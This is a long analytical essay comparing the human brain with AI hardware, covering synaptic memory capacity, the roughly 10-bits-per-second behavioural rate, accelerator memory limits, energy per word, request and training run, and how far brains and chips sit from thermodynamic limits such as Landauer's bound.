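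A stronger reason to think the usable amount is smaller is that the brain has to read a synapse with spikes, which often fail to trigger any release of neurotransmitter. The 4.7 bits are what an observer can read from a synapse with an electron microscope. If a spike has a one-in-ten chance of triggering release, Bartol and colleagues calculate that the synapse would have to average its response over 1,306 spikes to match the precision they measured, which takes about 22 minutes at one spike a second. They accept that a single spike can't read out the stored strength. A neuron can get a quicker answer by combining many synapses, but then it uses many synapses to represent one piece of information.

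Even without this noise, a network can recall much less information than its connections contain. One example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other. With 1,000 neurons, it has about 500,000 connections and can store about 138 random patterns of 1,000 bits each before recall breaks down. The strength of each connection then has one of 139 possible values, which takes about 7 bits to record. Recording all the strengths takes 3.5 million bits, but the network can recall only 138,000 bits, or 4% of that. The brain's learning rules are different, so its percentage could be higher or lower.

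### How much people remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, the physicist for whom the Landauer limit is named) estimated memory capacity without considering synapses. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took memory tests. Someone who remembers nothing can only guess, so he calculated how many bits people had kept from how much better they did than guessing. The results suggested that people add roughly one or two bits a second to long-term memory. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, that comes to about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

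Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculated a more generous figure by assuming that a person takes in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years and forgets nothing. The total is 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, a little under 4 gigabytes. They then added 0.8 gigabytes for the whole human genome, as if every letter controlled a separate feature of the brain's wiring, which brought the total to only about 5 gigabytes.

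The capacity of the synapses is between 470,000 and 4.7 million times Landauer's figure. Both can be right, because the first comes from counting the states of synapses and the second from testing people's memory. In the same way, a scanned page can take up several megabytes even though its text would fit in a few kilobytes. The size of the file depends on the scanner, and a program could change most of the dots without changing a word.

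Landauer speculated that the brain's spare capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. Zheng and Meister suggest that it leaves room for inefficient storage, since a neuron has to learn by rules that biology can carry out and may keep the same information in many places.

But memory tests probably miss a lot, because they measure facts and images that people can report or recognise, while much of what a brain learns is skill, such as riding a bicycle or following speech in a noisy room. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds very little information, giving the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of only 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex adapted. Narrowing the range from 180 degrees to 40 takes only about 2 bits.

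This example is too simple to support such a general conclusion. It covers one statistic of a scene, and learning to recognise thousands of faces must take far more than 2 bits. The senses also supply enough information to fill a much larger memory. They take in about 10⁹ bits a second, or 2 × 10¹⁸ bits over two billion waking seconds, and keeping one bit in every 4,000 would fill 59 terabytes. Much of that input is repetitive, and there is no evidence that the brain keeps so much, but nobody has measured how many bits a lifetime of skills takes up. Landauer's figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what people can report or recognise.

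### Behaviour at ten bits a second

The rate of 10 bits a second comes from Zheng and Meister's review of how quickly people do things. One of their examples is a skilled typist copying a handwritten text at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or about ten characters. Each character might seem to carry almost 5 bits, enough to pick one of 27 possibilities (26 letters and a space). But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and on average each one carries only about 1 bit. The typist's rate is therefore

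2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second.

In other words, the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, as Meister explained to The Transmitter. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which shows that they rely on the predictability of ordinary text.

Slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because memorising is slow too. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits a second. Rates for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39. "Ten bits a second" is therefore only a rough figure, and some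 everyday activities are three to five times faster.

The senses take in information much faster than behaviour expresses it. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second. The million fibres of the optic nerve carry at most about 10⁸ bits a second, at 50 spikes a second per fibre and 2 bits a spike. Zheng and Meister call the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output the sifting number, and put it at 10⁸.

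They also point out that one neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person's behaviour. That figure assumes several spikes a second. At the 0.1 to 1 spike a second that Carlsmith settled on, matching that rate would take 5 to 50 neurons, which is still a tiny part of the brain.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. He and Andrew Pruszynski published their objection in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

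Angle raises a similar objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calculates that describing a person's posture from just 14 groups of joints takes about 465 bits a second. Angle runs a company that makes brain implants, so he stands to gain financially if the brain has more to transmit. His figure also includes movements that the body's mechanics and the spinal cord may produce without any decision by the brain.

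The disagreement is largely about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate of 10 bits per second includes only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as hitting a different key, but not hitting the same key harder. This makes sense for typing, where only the text matters, but much less sense for someone slipping on ice, because small adjustments in many muscles determine whether they fall. Zheng and Meister have good evidence that people make deliberate choices slowly, but they haven't measured everything the brain controls.

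The rate is also a poor measure of how much computing the brain does. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion chess positions in three minutes before making a move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits, or less than 0.03 bits a second. A brain could likewise do a vast amount of computing to choose its next 10 bits.

### Fitting a brain's memory into a machine

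Olin-Ammentorp surveyed 170 AI accelerators (chips and systems built for running neural networks) and found that the largest could store 288 gigabytes. It would take 205 accelerators of that size to hold 59 terabytes and about 2,050 to hold 590 terabytes. Newer ones may hold somewhat more, but not hundreds of times more. One Blackwell chip provides more than twice the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. On these figures, matching the brain's memory takes at least 500 times as many accelerators as matching its arithmetic.

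The table shows how much hardware each estimate of the brain's memory implies.

| What the machine stores | Size | Accelerators of 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving neuron for every synapse | 460 to 4,600 TB | 1,600 to 16,000 |
| Strength of every synapse | 59 to 590 TB | 205 to 2,050 |
| Zheng and Meister's upper limit | 5 GB | 1/58 |
| Landauer's estimate | 0.125 GB | 1/2,300 |

Relative to the brain, a large cluster also has much more capacity for arithmetic than for memory. If OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, the cluster could do the arithmetic of 250,000 brains but hold the synaptic strengths of only about 50 to 490.

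Reading stored data quickly is harder than storing it. Twenty hard drives of 30 terabytes each can hold 600 terabytes, but reading just one from end to end takes more than a day. The brain doesn't have to fetch its stored connection strengths, but a machine does, so it needs memory that is both large and fast. The fastest kind takes up a lot of space on a chip because it uses six transistors for every bit. Olin-Ammentorp notes that these memory cells have not become significantly smaller in recent generations of chips.

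Even the larger memory beside the processor limits a chip's speed. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of it once, so a simulation that filled this memory with synapses and updated every one each millisecond would run 24 times slower than real time. Adding more chips with full memories wouldn't shorten the read time, because each chip would still have its own 80 gigabytes to read. Filling only 1/24 of each chip's memory would solve this but require 24 times as many chips. Reading only the synapses that receive spikes would help a great deal, although chips read scattered numbers much more slowly than consecutive ones.

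Language models have the same problem. A model normally reads its weights once for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If a model's weights fill an H100's memory, the chip can produce about 40 tokens a second for one user. Olin-Ammentorp counts about two tokens to a word, so this is 20 words a second, ten times as fast as the typist. But for each token, the chip uses each weight in only one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit weights, that is about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of what the chip can do.

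Companies get around this by batching, or serving many requests together. If a chip serves a hundred users at once, it does a hundred times as much useful arithmetic each time it reads a weight, though each user waits a little longer for the next token. Batching also shares the energy used to move the weights across all the requests.

The models are still much smaller than the brain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but some Chinese developers do. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion weights, and DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion. The human brain has about 60 to 600 times as many synapses as V4 has weights. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, which greatly reduces how much a chip has to read, but the machine still has to keep all one trillion in memory.

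V4 would not necessarily need to be 60 times bigger to match a person, because a weight and a synapse are not equivalent. Large language models already answer questions on more subjects than any one person has studied, which is some evidence that a machine can store knowledge in far fewer connections than the brain has. This is weaker evidence about skills such as moving a body, which a language model doesn't have to learn.

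Memory could become a bigger obstacle if machines learned as people do. A person's synapses change with experience, so no two people have the same ones. Batching works only because every user shares the same weights. If a thousand copies of a model each changed their own weights as they learned, the operator would need memory for a thousand sets and would have to read each one separately. It could avoid this by keeping one shared set of weights and storing what each copy learns in separate notes. If Landauer's estimate is right, a single 288-gigabyte accelerator could hold the notes from about 2,300 human lifetimes.

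## What twenty watts buy: energy per task in brains and machines

A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a rack of 72 AI chips draws about 140 kilowatts, thousands of times as much. The rack can also answer hundreds of people in the time a brain answers one, so it is fairer to compare the energy each needs to finish the same task than the rate at which each uses energy. By that measure, machines already use less energy than the brain to produce short pieces of text, but they use vastly more to learn.

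### Where the brain's energy goes

Neurons use much of the brain's energy to pump out the sodium that enters with each signal they send or receive. The pumps use one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions. Sodium also leaks in while a neuron is silent, so the cell uses energy even then to maintain its resting potential, the voltage that makes signalling possible.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how much energy each signalling process uses in rodent grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They attributed 47% of the signalling energy to spikes, 13% to maintaining resting potentials, and 34% to the currents that flow in receiving neurons in response to glutamate, the most common neurotransmitter.

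The share for spikes was too high because it relied on old measurements from the giant axon of the squid, where a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs. Later experiments found that a spike in a mammal's cortical neuron lets in only 24% more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the shares with the new figure. The share for spikes fell to 21%, and the share for the receiving side of the synapse rose to 50%. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* adds that the early budgets probably assumed too low a chance of a spike releasing neurotransmitter, which is another reason to think synapses use the most energy.

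These percentages leave out upkeep, such as replacing proteins and carrying materials along the axon. Howarth and colleagues cite estimates that upkeep uses from 25% of all the energy consumed in rodent grey matter to 50% of that consumed in the whole brain.

Energy budgets for the human brain differ much more. Lennie estimated that only 13% of the human cortex's energy goes to reversing the ion flows that spikes cause, including those at synapses. Maintaining resting potentials takes another 38%, and nearly all the rest goes to upkeep. A newer budget in *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts signalling at about 70% of the energy used in grey matter, but only 18% in white matter.

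The firing rate could explain most of this difference. Lennie's 13% corresponds to 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. At one spike per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the same ion flows would use about six times as much energy, or 81 units for every 87 used by everything else, so spikes would account for nearly half of the total.

### Sending signals and adding them up

Another way to divide the brain's energy use is between computation and communication. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, count a neuron's adding up of its inputs as computation, and the spikes and neurotransmitter release that carry the result to other neurons as communication. The factor of 35 comes from figures in an earlier version of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, which gives 0.1 watts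 for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for communication. Both figures cover only the energy supplied by ATP, so they exclude what cells lose in making ATP from glucose.

The factor of 35 is hard to reconcile with the other budgets. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of the signalling energy to the receiving side of the synapse, where a neuron's inputs arrive. If all of that counts as adding up inputs, communication can't use more energy than computation. Their budget is for rats, but the difference between rats and people is unlikely to raise the ratio from one to 35. So the exact figure depends heavily on what Levy and Calvert chose to count. A safer conclusion is that sending signals takes a large part of the cortex's energy, since all the budgets show this.

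If signals take a lot of energy, that would help to explain why most of the brain's connections are short and why few neurons are active at once. It would also help to explain why, according to one theory that Jamadar and colleagues discuss, the brain predicts its sensory input and mainly passes on the errors.

### Why hard thinking barely raises the total

Jamadar and colleagues report that concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or one watt. An hour of hard mental work therefore takes about 3,600 joules more than an hour of rest, which is a little less than one kilocalorie.

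One reason is that most of the energy goes to things that don't depend on the task, such as upkeep, resting potentials and storing recent memories. Another is that a task uses only part of the brain. Lennie cites measurements in which the visual cortex used about 50% more glucose when people went from darkness or closed eyes to a rich, flickering scene. But the visual cortex is a small part of the brain, and some regions that are active at rest use less energy during a task.

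Jamadar and colleagues describe a theoretical argument that a resting brain stays so active to keep its neurons ready to respond. By this argument, a quieter brain would save energy but be slow to start any task. Experiments partly fit this. In one brain-imaging study they describe, the large change came when people went from rest to an easy version of a task, and making the task harder added little.

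A brain's energy bill therefore depends almost entirely on how long a task takes, and hardly at all on how difficult it is.

### Energy per word and per operation

Olin-Ammentorp used this to compare people with language models. People in conversation speak at about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 words a second, so a 20-watt brain uses

20 joules a second ÷ 3.3 words a second = 6 joules a word.

A brain running on 20 watts uses 12 joules per word when a person speaks at 100 words a minute, and 4 joules at 300 words a minute. The figures for machines come from published measurements of 12 language models on recent Nvidia chips, with the energy per token doubled because a word is about two tokens. The models used clearly less energy per word than the brain.

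His second comparison gives the opposite result. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in his survey fall below the lower figure. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers come close to it or pass it, and he thinks the gap could close within a decade.

Both results can be right because the brain performs far more operations per word. At 6 joules a word, it performs at least 2 × 10¹³ synaptic operations. A model that uses 32 billion weights for each token, as Kimi K2 does, needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds per word, over 300 times fewer. A chip can therefore use ten times as much energy per operation and still use much less per word.

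The comparison by operations is less reliable than the comparison by words, because words are much easier to count. With Carlsmith's range of firing rates, 0.1 to 1 spike a second, the brain could perform anywhere from 0.5 to 50 trillion operations per joule. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* mentions a definition by which the brain does the equivalent of at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on about 15 watts. That is nearly 7,000 trillion per joule, far more than any chip achieves.

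But a person who is talking is also watching the listener's face, standing upright and digesting food. Olin-Ammentorp replies that the brain can't switch these jobs off, so they belong in the total. That's reasonable for measuring the energy a person needs to produce a sentence, but not for measuring how efficiently the brain handles language. If talking raises the brain's power by 5%, as other tasks do, the extra energy is only 0.3 joules a word. This second figure is too low, since the extra watt would be useless without the other 20, so a fair figure for language is somewhere between 0.3 and 6 joules a word.

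The comparison also doesn't account for quality. A word of nonsense counts the same as a word of good advice, even though the energy a model needs depends heavily on how capable it is.

### Why moving data costs machines so much

Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, compare the energy a chip uses for arithmetic with the energy it uses to fetch the numbers. Over several generations of chips, the energy for one 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The energy to fetch 64 bits from ordinary memory outside the processor stayed at about 1,300 picojoules, which is now 1,000 times as much as the operation uses. The faster memory beside an AI processor needs 250 to 450 picojoules, roughly 190 to 340 times as much as the operation. The ratio is even higher for simpler arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities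 mitigate communication costs* cites figures showing that fetching two 32-bit numbers takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

Sending a bit farther across a chip takes more energy because the chip has to charge the wire that carries it. Charging the wire takes ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, which grows with its length. Long wires also need extra circuits to keep the signal strong. Lee and Bruck cite studies in which the energy grows with the distance raised to a power between 1 and 3, a range that includes Cannell's power of 1 and Dettmers's power of 2.

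Language models would lose much of their energy advantage per word without batching. Suppose a model uses 32 billion weights of 8 bits each for every token. A 64-bit fetch brings eight weights, so reading them all takes four billion fetches, which use 1 to 1.8 joules. For a word of two tokens that is 2 to 3.6 joules, up to 60% of what the brain uses, before counting any arithmetic or cooling. If one reading of the weights serves a hundred users, the energy falls to less than 0.04 joules a word. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly m + k/b, where k is the energy needed to load the weights, b is the number of requests in the batch, and m is the energy each token needs regardless of batch size.

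Lee and Bruck contrast this with the brain, where they say most of the energy goes on computing. Their evidence is thin. They divide 20 watts by 10¹⁸ operations a second to get 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, and infer that the brain must use less energy moving data than computing with it. But 10¹⁸ is more than 1,000 times Olin-Ammentorp's count of synaptic operations, and we can't tell from the energy per operation how much of it went on moving signals. Levy and Calvert did estimate the energy used to move signals, and concluded that it is more than the brain uses to compute.

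Brains and chips both spend a lot on communication, but a chip has to move its weights as well as its signals.

Engineers can avoid some of this by building arithmetic circuits into the memory itself. UPMEM, which makes such chips, reported that one operation on 64-bit numbers took 170 picojoules instead of 3,010. But in independent tests of its hardware, some database operations used 11 to 20% less energy than on conventional machines, and others used 58% more.

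Lee and Bruck warn that the energy needed to move data could limit the growth of AI. Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, and so has some interest in where the industry invests. The warning also seems too strong for large data centres, where batching already spreads this energy use over many users. It applies better to a robot or a phone, which serves only one user.

### From words to whole requests

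Energy per word is a less useful measure when most of the words are hidden. Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may see none of it. Mytton (2026) adds in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an AI agent can turn one request into many model calls, searches and checks. The energy for a whole request includes all of this.

Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) collects energy estimates, including Google's for a typical text prompt to Gemini, Epoch AI's for long prompts, and the International Energy Agency's for agents. Ostrovsky's guide for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), adds a figure for free chatbots that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The last column of the table shows how long a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

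| Request | Energy (watt-hours) | Running time of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Gemini, May 2025 | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 | 1.8 minutes |
| Standard request to an agent | 1.1 | 3.3 minutes |
| Prompt of 7,500 words | 2.5 | 7.5 minutes |
| Prompt of 75,000 words | 40 | 2 hours |
| Request to an agent with reasoning | 50 | 2.5 hours |

A machine uses far less energy than a brain to write a short answer. A person who takes half an hour to write a page of advice uses 10 watt-hours of brain energy, and a free chatbot uses about a seventeenth of that. The gap is smaller for reading, but the machine still uses less. At 250 words a minute, a person takes half an hour and 10 watt-hours to read 7,500 words, while the model uses 2.5 watt-hours. None of these ratios is close to the factor of 2.7 × 10¹³ that Stiefel and Coggan derived from simulating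 neurons.

Agents that reason at length are closer to the brain in energy per task. The agency's 50 watt-hours covers only the chips, which Epoch AI finds account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. Cooling, networking and the rest could bring the total to 125 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 6.25 hours. An agent that does two days of an expert's work with that energy uses less than the expert's brain would, but one that does an hour's work uses about six times as much. Failed attempts use energy too, so an agent that succeeds half the time needs about 250 watt-hours for each job it completes.

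The comparison also depends on whether the expert's total includes the whole body, which uses about 100 watts. Arguably it should if the agent's total includes cooling, and 125 watt-hours would then cover only an hour and a quarter of the expert's time. An even broader count would add the electricity that supports the expert's way of life. Our World in Data puts average electricity consumption in the European Union at 17,000 watt-hours per person per day, equivalent to a steady 700 watts.

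All these figures may soon be out of date. Global Footprint Network (2026) notes that the electricity used for Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. The energy for a typical job may not fall as quickly, because companies also use the savings to run larger models and let them reason for longer.

### The energy of learning

A brain running at 20 watts uses 5.3 megawatt-hours by the age of 30, which covers its growth and education. In *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020), Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues thought it striking that training one language model took as much energy as a brain uses in six years. Training runs have since become far larger.

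| Training run | Energy (megawatt-hours) | Brains run for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Language model described in 2020 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 310,000 | 59,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 630,000 to 840,000 | 120,000 to 160,000 |

The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is Epoch AI's estimate, as cited by Our World in Data. The figure for Astra assumes that 100,000 chips drew 290 megawatts for 90 to 120 days, a duration that has been reported but not confirmed. Both figures leave out experiments and abandoned models, which Ostrovsky says take many times as much computing as the final run.

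If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate, most of this gap comes from how machines learn rather than from their chips. Astra's training took roughly 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, and the brain would be about 130 times more efficient per operation. Multiplying the two gives 130,000, in the middle of the range in the table. If the brain does more computing than that estimate, the first factor shrinks and the second grows by the same proportion.

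The energy used to train a model can be divided among everyone who uses it. Ostrovsky puts ChatGPT's audience at roughly a billion people a week in June 2026. If a model that took 700,000 megawatt-hours to train served that many people, each person's share would be 0.7 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for 35 hours. Training therefore takes a great deal of energy for a machine that does one expert's work, but little relative to the output of a machine that does the work of millions.

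Some people object that a newborn's brain isn't blank, while a model starts with random weights, so the brain's total should include the energy used by evolution. Olin-Ammentorp lists evolution as the slowest form of human learning. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had each run a brain for 30 years, those brains would have used more than a million times as much energy as Grok 4's training. That estimate leaves out all the species humans evolved from.

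But evolution's energy counts toward language models as well as brains, because developers train the models on text written by people with evolved brains. A model inherits what people worked out over thousands of years, just as a child inherits a genome. If the question is how much energy it takes to produce one more educated person or one more trained model, neither evolution nor the writing of the internet should count.

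Counting the whole body's energy use, rather than just the brain's, makes less difference. Olin-Ammentorp uses 100 watts for learning because, he argues, people learn by moving around and gathering information with their whole bodies. At that rate, he finds, 25 years of human life takes about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. Including the body raises the 30-year total from 5 to 26 megawatt-hours per person, so Astra's training still took as much energy as at least 24,000 people use in 30 years.

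### A data centre's power in brains

The largest AI data centre in operation is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. That would power 47 million brains. Ostrovsky mentions a new Meta data centre whose first phase, due by early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, enough for 85 million brains. All eight billion human brains run on about 160 gigawatts, roughly five times the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

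Colossus 2 uses as much power as 47 million brains, but we can't infer from this how much thinking it could do. At about 3 kilowatts for each Blackwell chip, including cooling, a site of that size could run some 320,000 chips and do about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that equals 800,000 brains. If it takes 10¹³, the site would equal 80 million brains, more than the 47 million that the same power could run, and if it takes 10¹⁷, only 8,000.

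Measuring the site by its output gives another very different number. At 0.6 watt-hours a prompt, 946 megawatts would be enough for about 1.6 billion chatbot answers an hour. If a person takes half an hour to write each answer, nearly 800 million people would have to write at the same time to match that output.

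## How far brains and chips are from thermodynamic limits

The energy a brain or a chip needs for a task depends on its design, but physics also sets a minimum, because a computer that erases information has to release heat. Estimates of the brain's energy use relative to this minimum range from about 1.3 times to 70 billion times. Most of the disagreement is about which operations to count and which kinds of computer to allow.

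### Why erasing a bit releases heat

When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell ends up in the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1. But the laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so someone who knew the exact position and motion of every particle after the reset could in principle work out what the cell had held. Information about the old value must therefore remain somewhere outside the cell, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat.

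The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least possible amount in 1961. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states. Going from two states to one lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, so its surroundings have to gain at least that much. At temperature T this takes kT ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is

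1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain running on 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

The formula assumes the cell was equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* criticizes the usual explanation for leaving the meaning of entropy unclear, and the meaning affects the answer. A cell that holds a 0 nine times out of ten contains 0.47 bits of information on average, so resetting it can release about half as much heat.

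Erasing data releases so little heat that nobody measured it for 50 years. Johnston (2012) reported in *Wiping data will cost you energy* that physicists finally measured it by trapping a tiny bead in a pair of wells made with a laser and tracking it as it moved between them.

Sandberg gives a lower figure for the limit at body temperature, 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and so a higher ceiling for the brain, 1.6 × 10²² erasures a second. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), since that gives 1.29 × 10⁻²¹ joules. His ceiling is therefore about 2.3 times too high, which is a small error compared with the other uncertainties.

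Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but on Earth it doesn't save energy overall. At 3.1 kelvin, erasing a bit releases a hundredth as much heat as at 310 kelvin. But even a perfect refrigerator would use 99 joules to move each joule of that heat to surroundings at 310 kelvin, so the total energy would be the same as erasing the bit at 310 kelvin. Cold computers save energy on erasure only in places that are already cold, such as deep space.

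### From erasures to operations per second

Carlsmith's "limit method" uses this ceiling to check his other estimates of the brain's computing. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. For example, an AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three of the four possible inputs give 0, so the output usually doesn't reveal what the inputs were.

If each FLOP erased one bit, a 20-watt computer at body temperature could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If each erased eight bits, as it might when working on 8-bit numbers, the maximum would be about 10²¹. Current multiplier circuits erase hundreds of bits per operation, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

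These limits apply to computers that do standard arithmetic, which the brain doesn't do. To apply them to the brain, Carlsmith has to assume that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a machine would need to match it. That assumption doesn't hold for physical systems in general. Three planets orbiting a star erase almost nothing, yet predicting their positions a million years ahead takes an enormous number of FLOP. If neurons exploited physics in a similar way, a machine might need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to match them.

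Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because he defers to the experts he consulted. The assumption seems reasonable for the brain, since neurons work by letting ions flow down their electrochemical gradients and pumping them back, and both steps release heat.

The limit also makes the highest estimates of the brain's computing harder to believe. Modeling a whole brain with the deep networks that imitate single cortical neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If neurons did that much computing, the brain could erase only about three bits per FLOP, even if it spent no energy on upkeep. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10²² FLOP/s for simulating the brain's electrical activity exceeds the number of bits the brain could erase per second. The estimate can still be correct, because simulating a physical process in detail can take far more computation than the process performs.

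In one of two estimates of how far the brain is from the thermodynamic limit, Sandberg assumed that each synapse does as much computing as a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation of it, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. He also assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 8,000 synapses each, and one erased bit per FLOP. The brain would then use 16.6 times the minimum energy, or about seven times after correcting the logarithm in his calculation. On this basis he called synapses "actually fairly computationally efficient".

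In the other estimate, Sandberg used a simple mathematical model in which a neuron loses roughly one bit of information per spike. At one spike a second, 10¹¹ neurons lose 10¹¹ bits a second, which must release at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts of heat. By this estimate, the brain uses 70 billion times the minimum power. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and neither estimate shows how much information the brain must erase to think.

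### Cannell's case for a much higher minimum

In 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses roughly half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. He reasoned that a neuron pumps thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite to send a signal, which seems wasteful if a single bit needs only 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Cannell thinks the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is too low a minimum for a working computer, and in *Brain Efficiency* he raises it in three ways. He gives energies in electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). The Landauer limit is about 0.02 eV.

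A computer keeps a 0 from turning into a 1 with an energy barrier between the two states, but random thermal motion sometimes pushes a bit over it. The chance of this falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. By Cannell's figures, a bit at 0.02 eV is wrong about half the time and so useless. At 0.1 eV, it is wrong about 1% of the time, and at 1 eV only about twice in 10¹⁷. He therefore puts the practical energy of a bit at 0.1 to 1 eV, or up to 50 times the Landauer limit.

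He then models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along. Each tile uses one bit's worth of energy, so sending a bit takes 0.1 to 1 eV per nanometre. He estimates that the brain has roughly a million kilometres of axons and dendrites. If they carry 10 bits a second on average, moving signals takes about 1 watt at high reliability or 0.1 watts at low reliability. Levy and Calvert estimated that communication in the cortex uses 3.5 watts, so on this view the brain's wiring is already close to the best possible energy efficiency.

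Finally, Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, in which the size of a current represents a number. A current consists of separate charged particles, and the number that cross varies at random by about its square root. Distinguishing 256 levels, which is 8-bit precision, requires a gap between levels at least as large as this variation. With 65,536 particles, the gap and the variation are both 256 particles. Cannell's more careful calculation gives about 100,000 particles. At roughly 0.1 eV per particle, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second would need about 0.1 to 1 watt.

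Wires and synapses together then need between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's power as 10 watts and concludes that this is within about an order of magnitude of the minimum power for a brain of its size.

The synapse estimate depends heavily on the assumed precision. Bartol and colleagues measured 4.7 bits in rats, which corresponds to 26 distinct strengths per synapse. At that precision, about 700 particles would be enough, and the minimum energy would be roughly a hundredth of Cannell's estimate. Cannell answers that synapses vary and that the most precise ones dominate the total. He also notes that the number of ions that cross at a real synapse is close to his prediction. This shows that the brain uses about that many ions, but doesn't show that it needs that many.

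### Recovering the energy of a bit

DaemonicSigil, a user of the forum LessWrong, answered him in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but denies that a computer has to lose all that energy whenever it erases the bit. In principle, the computer can recover all of it except kT ln 2.

DaemonicSigil also sees no reason to do the multiplication with analog currents. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits. Even if the computer erases all of them, the minimum energy it must release is 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV, whereas Cannell's analog version needs about 6,000 eV.

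Moving a bit needn't use any energy either. A hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down at the other end can recover the energy used to launch it. Superconducting wires and light can also carry signals with little loss. Cannell called superconductors impractical, but DaemonicSigil objected that this is a claim about engineering, whereas "thermodynamic limit" suggests a limit that no future inventor could get around.

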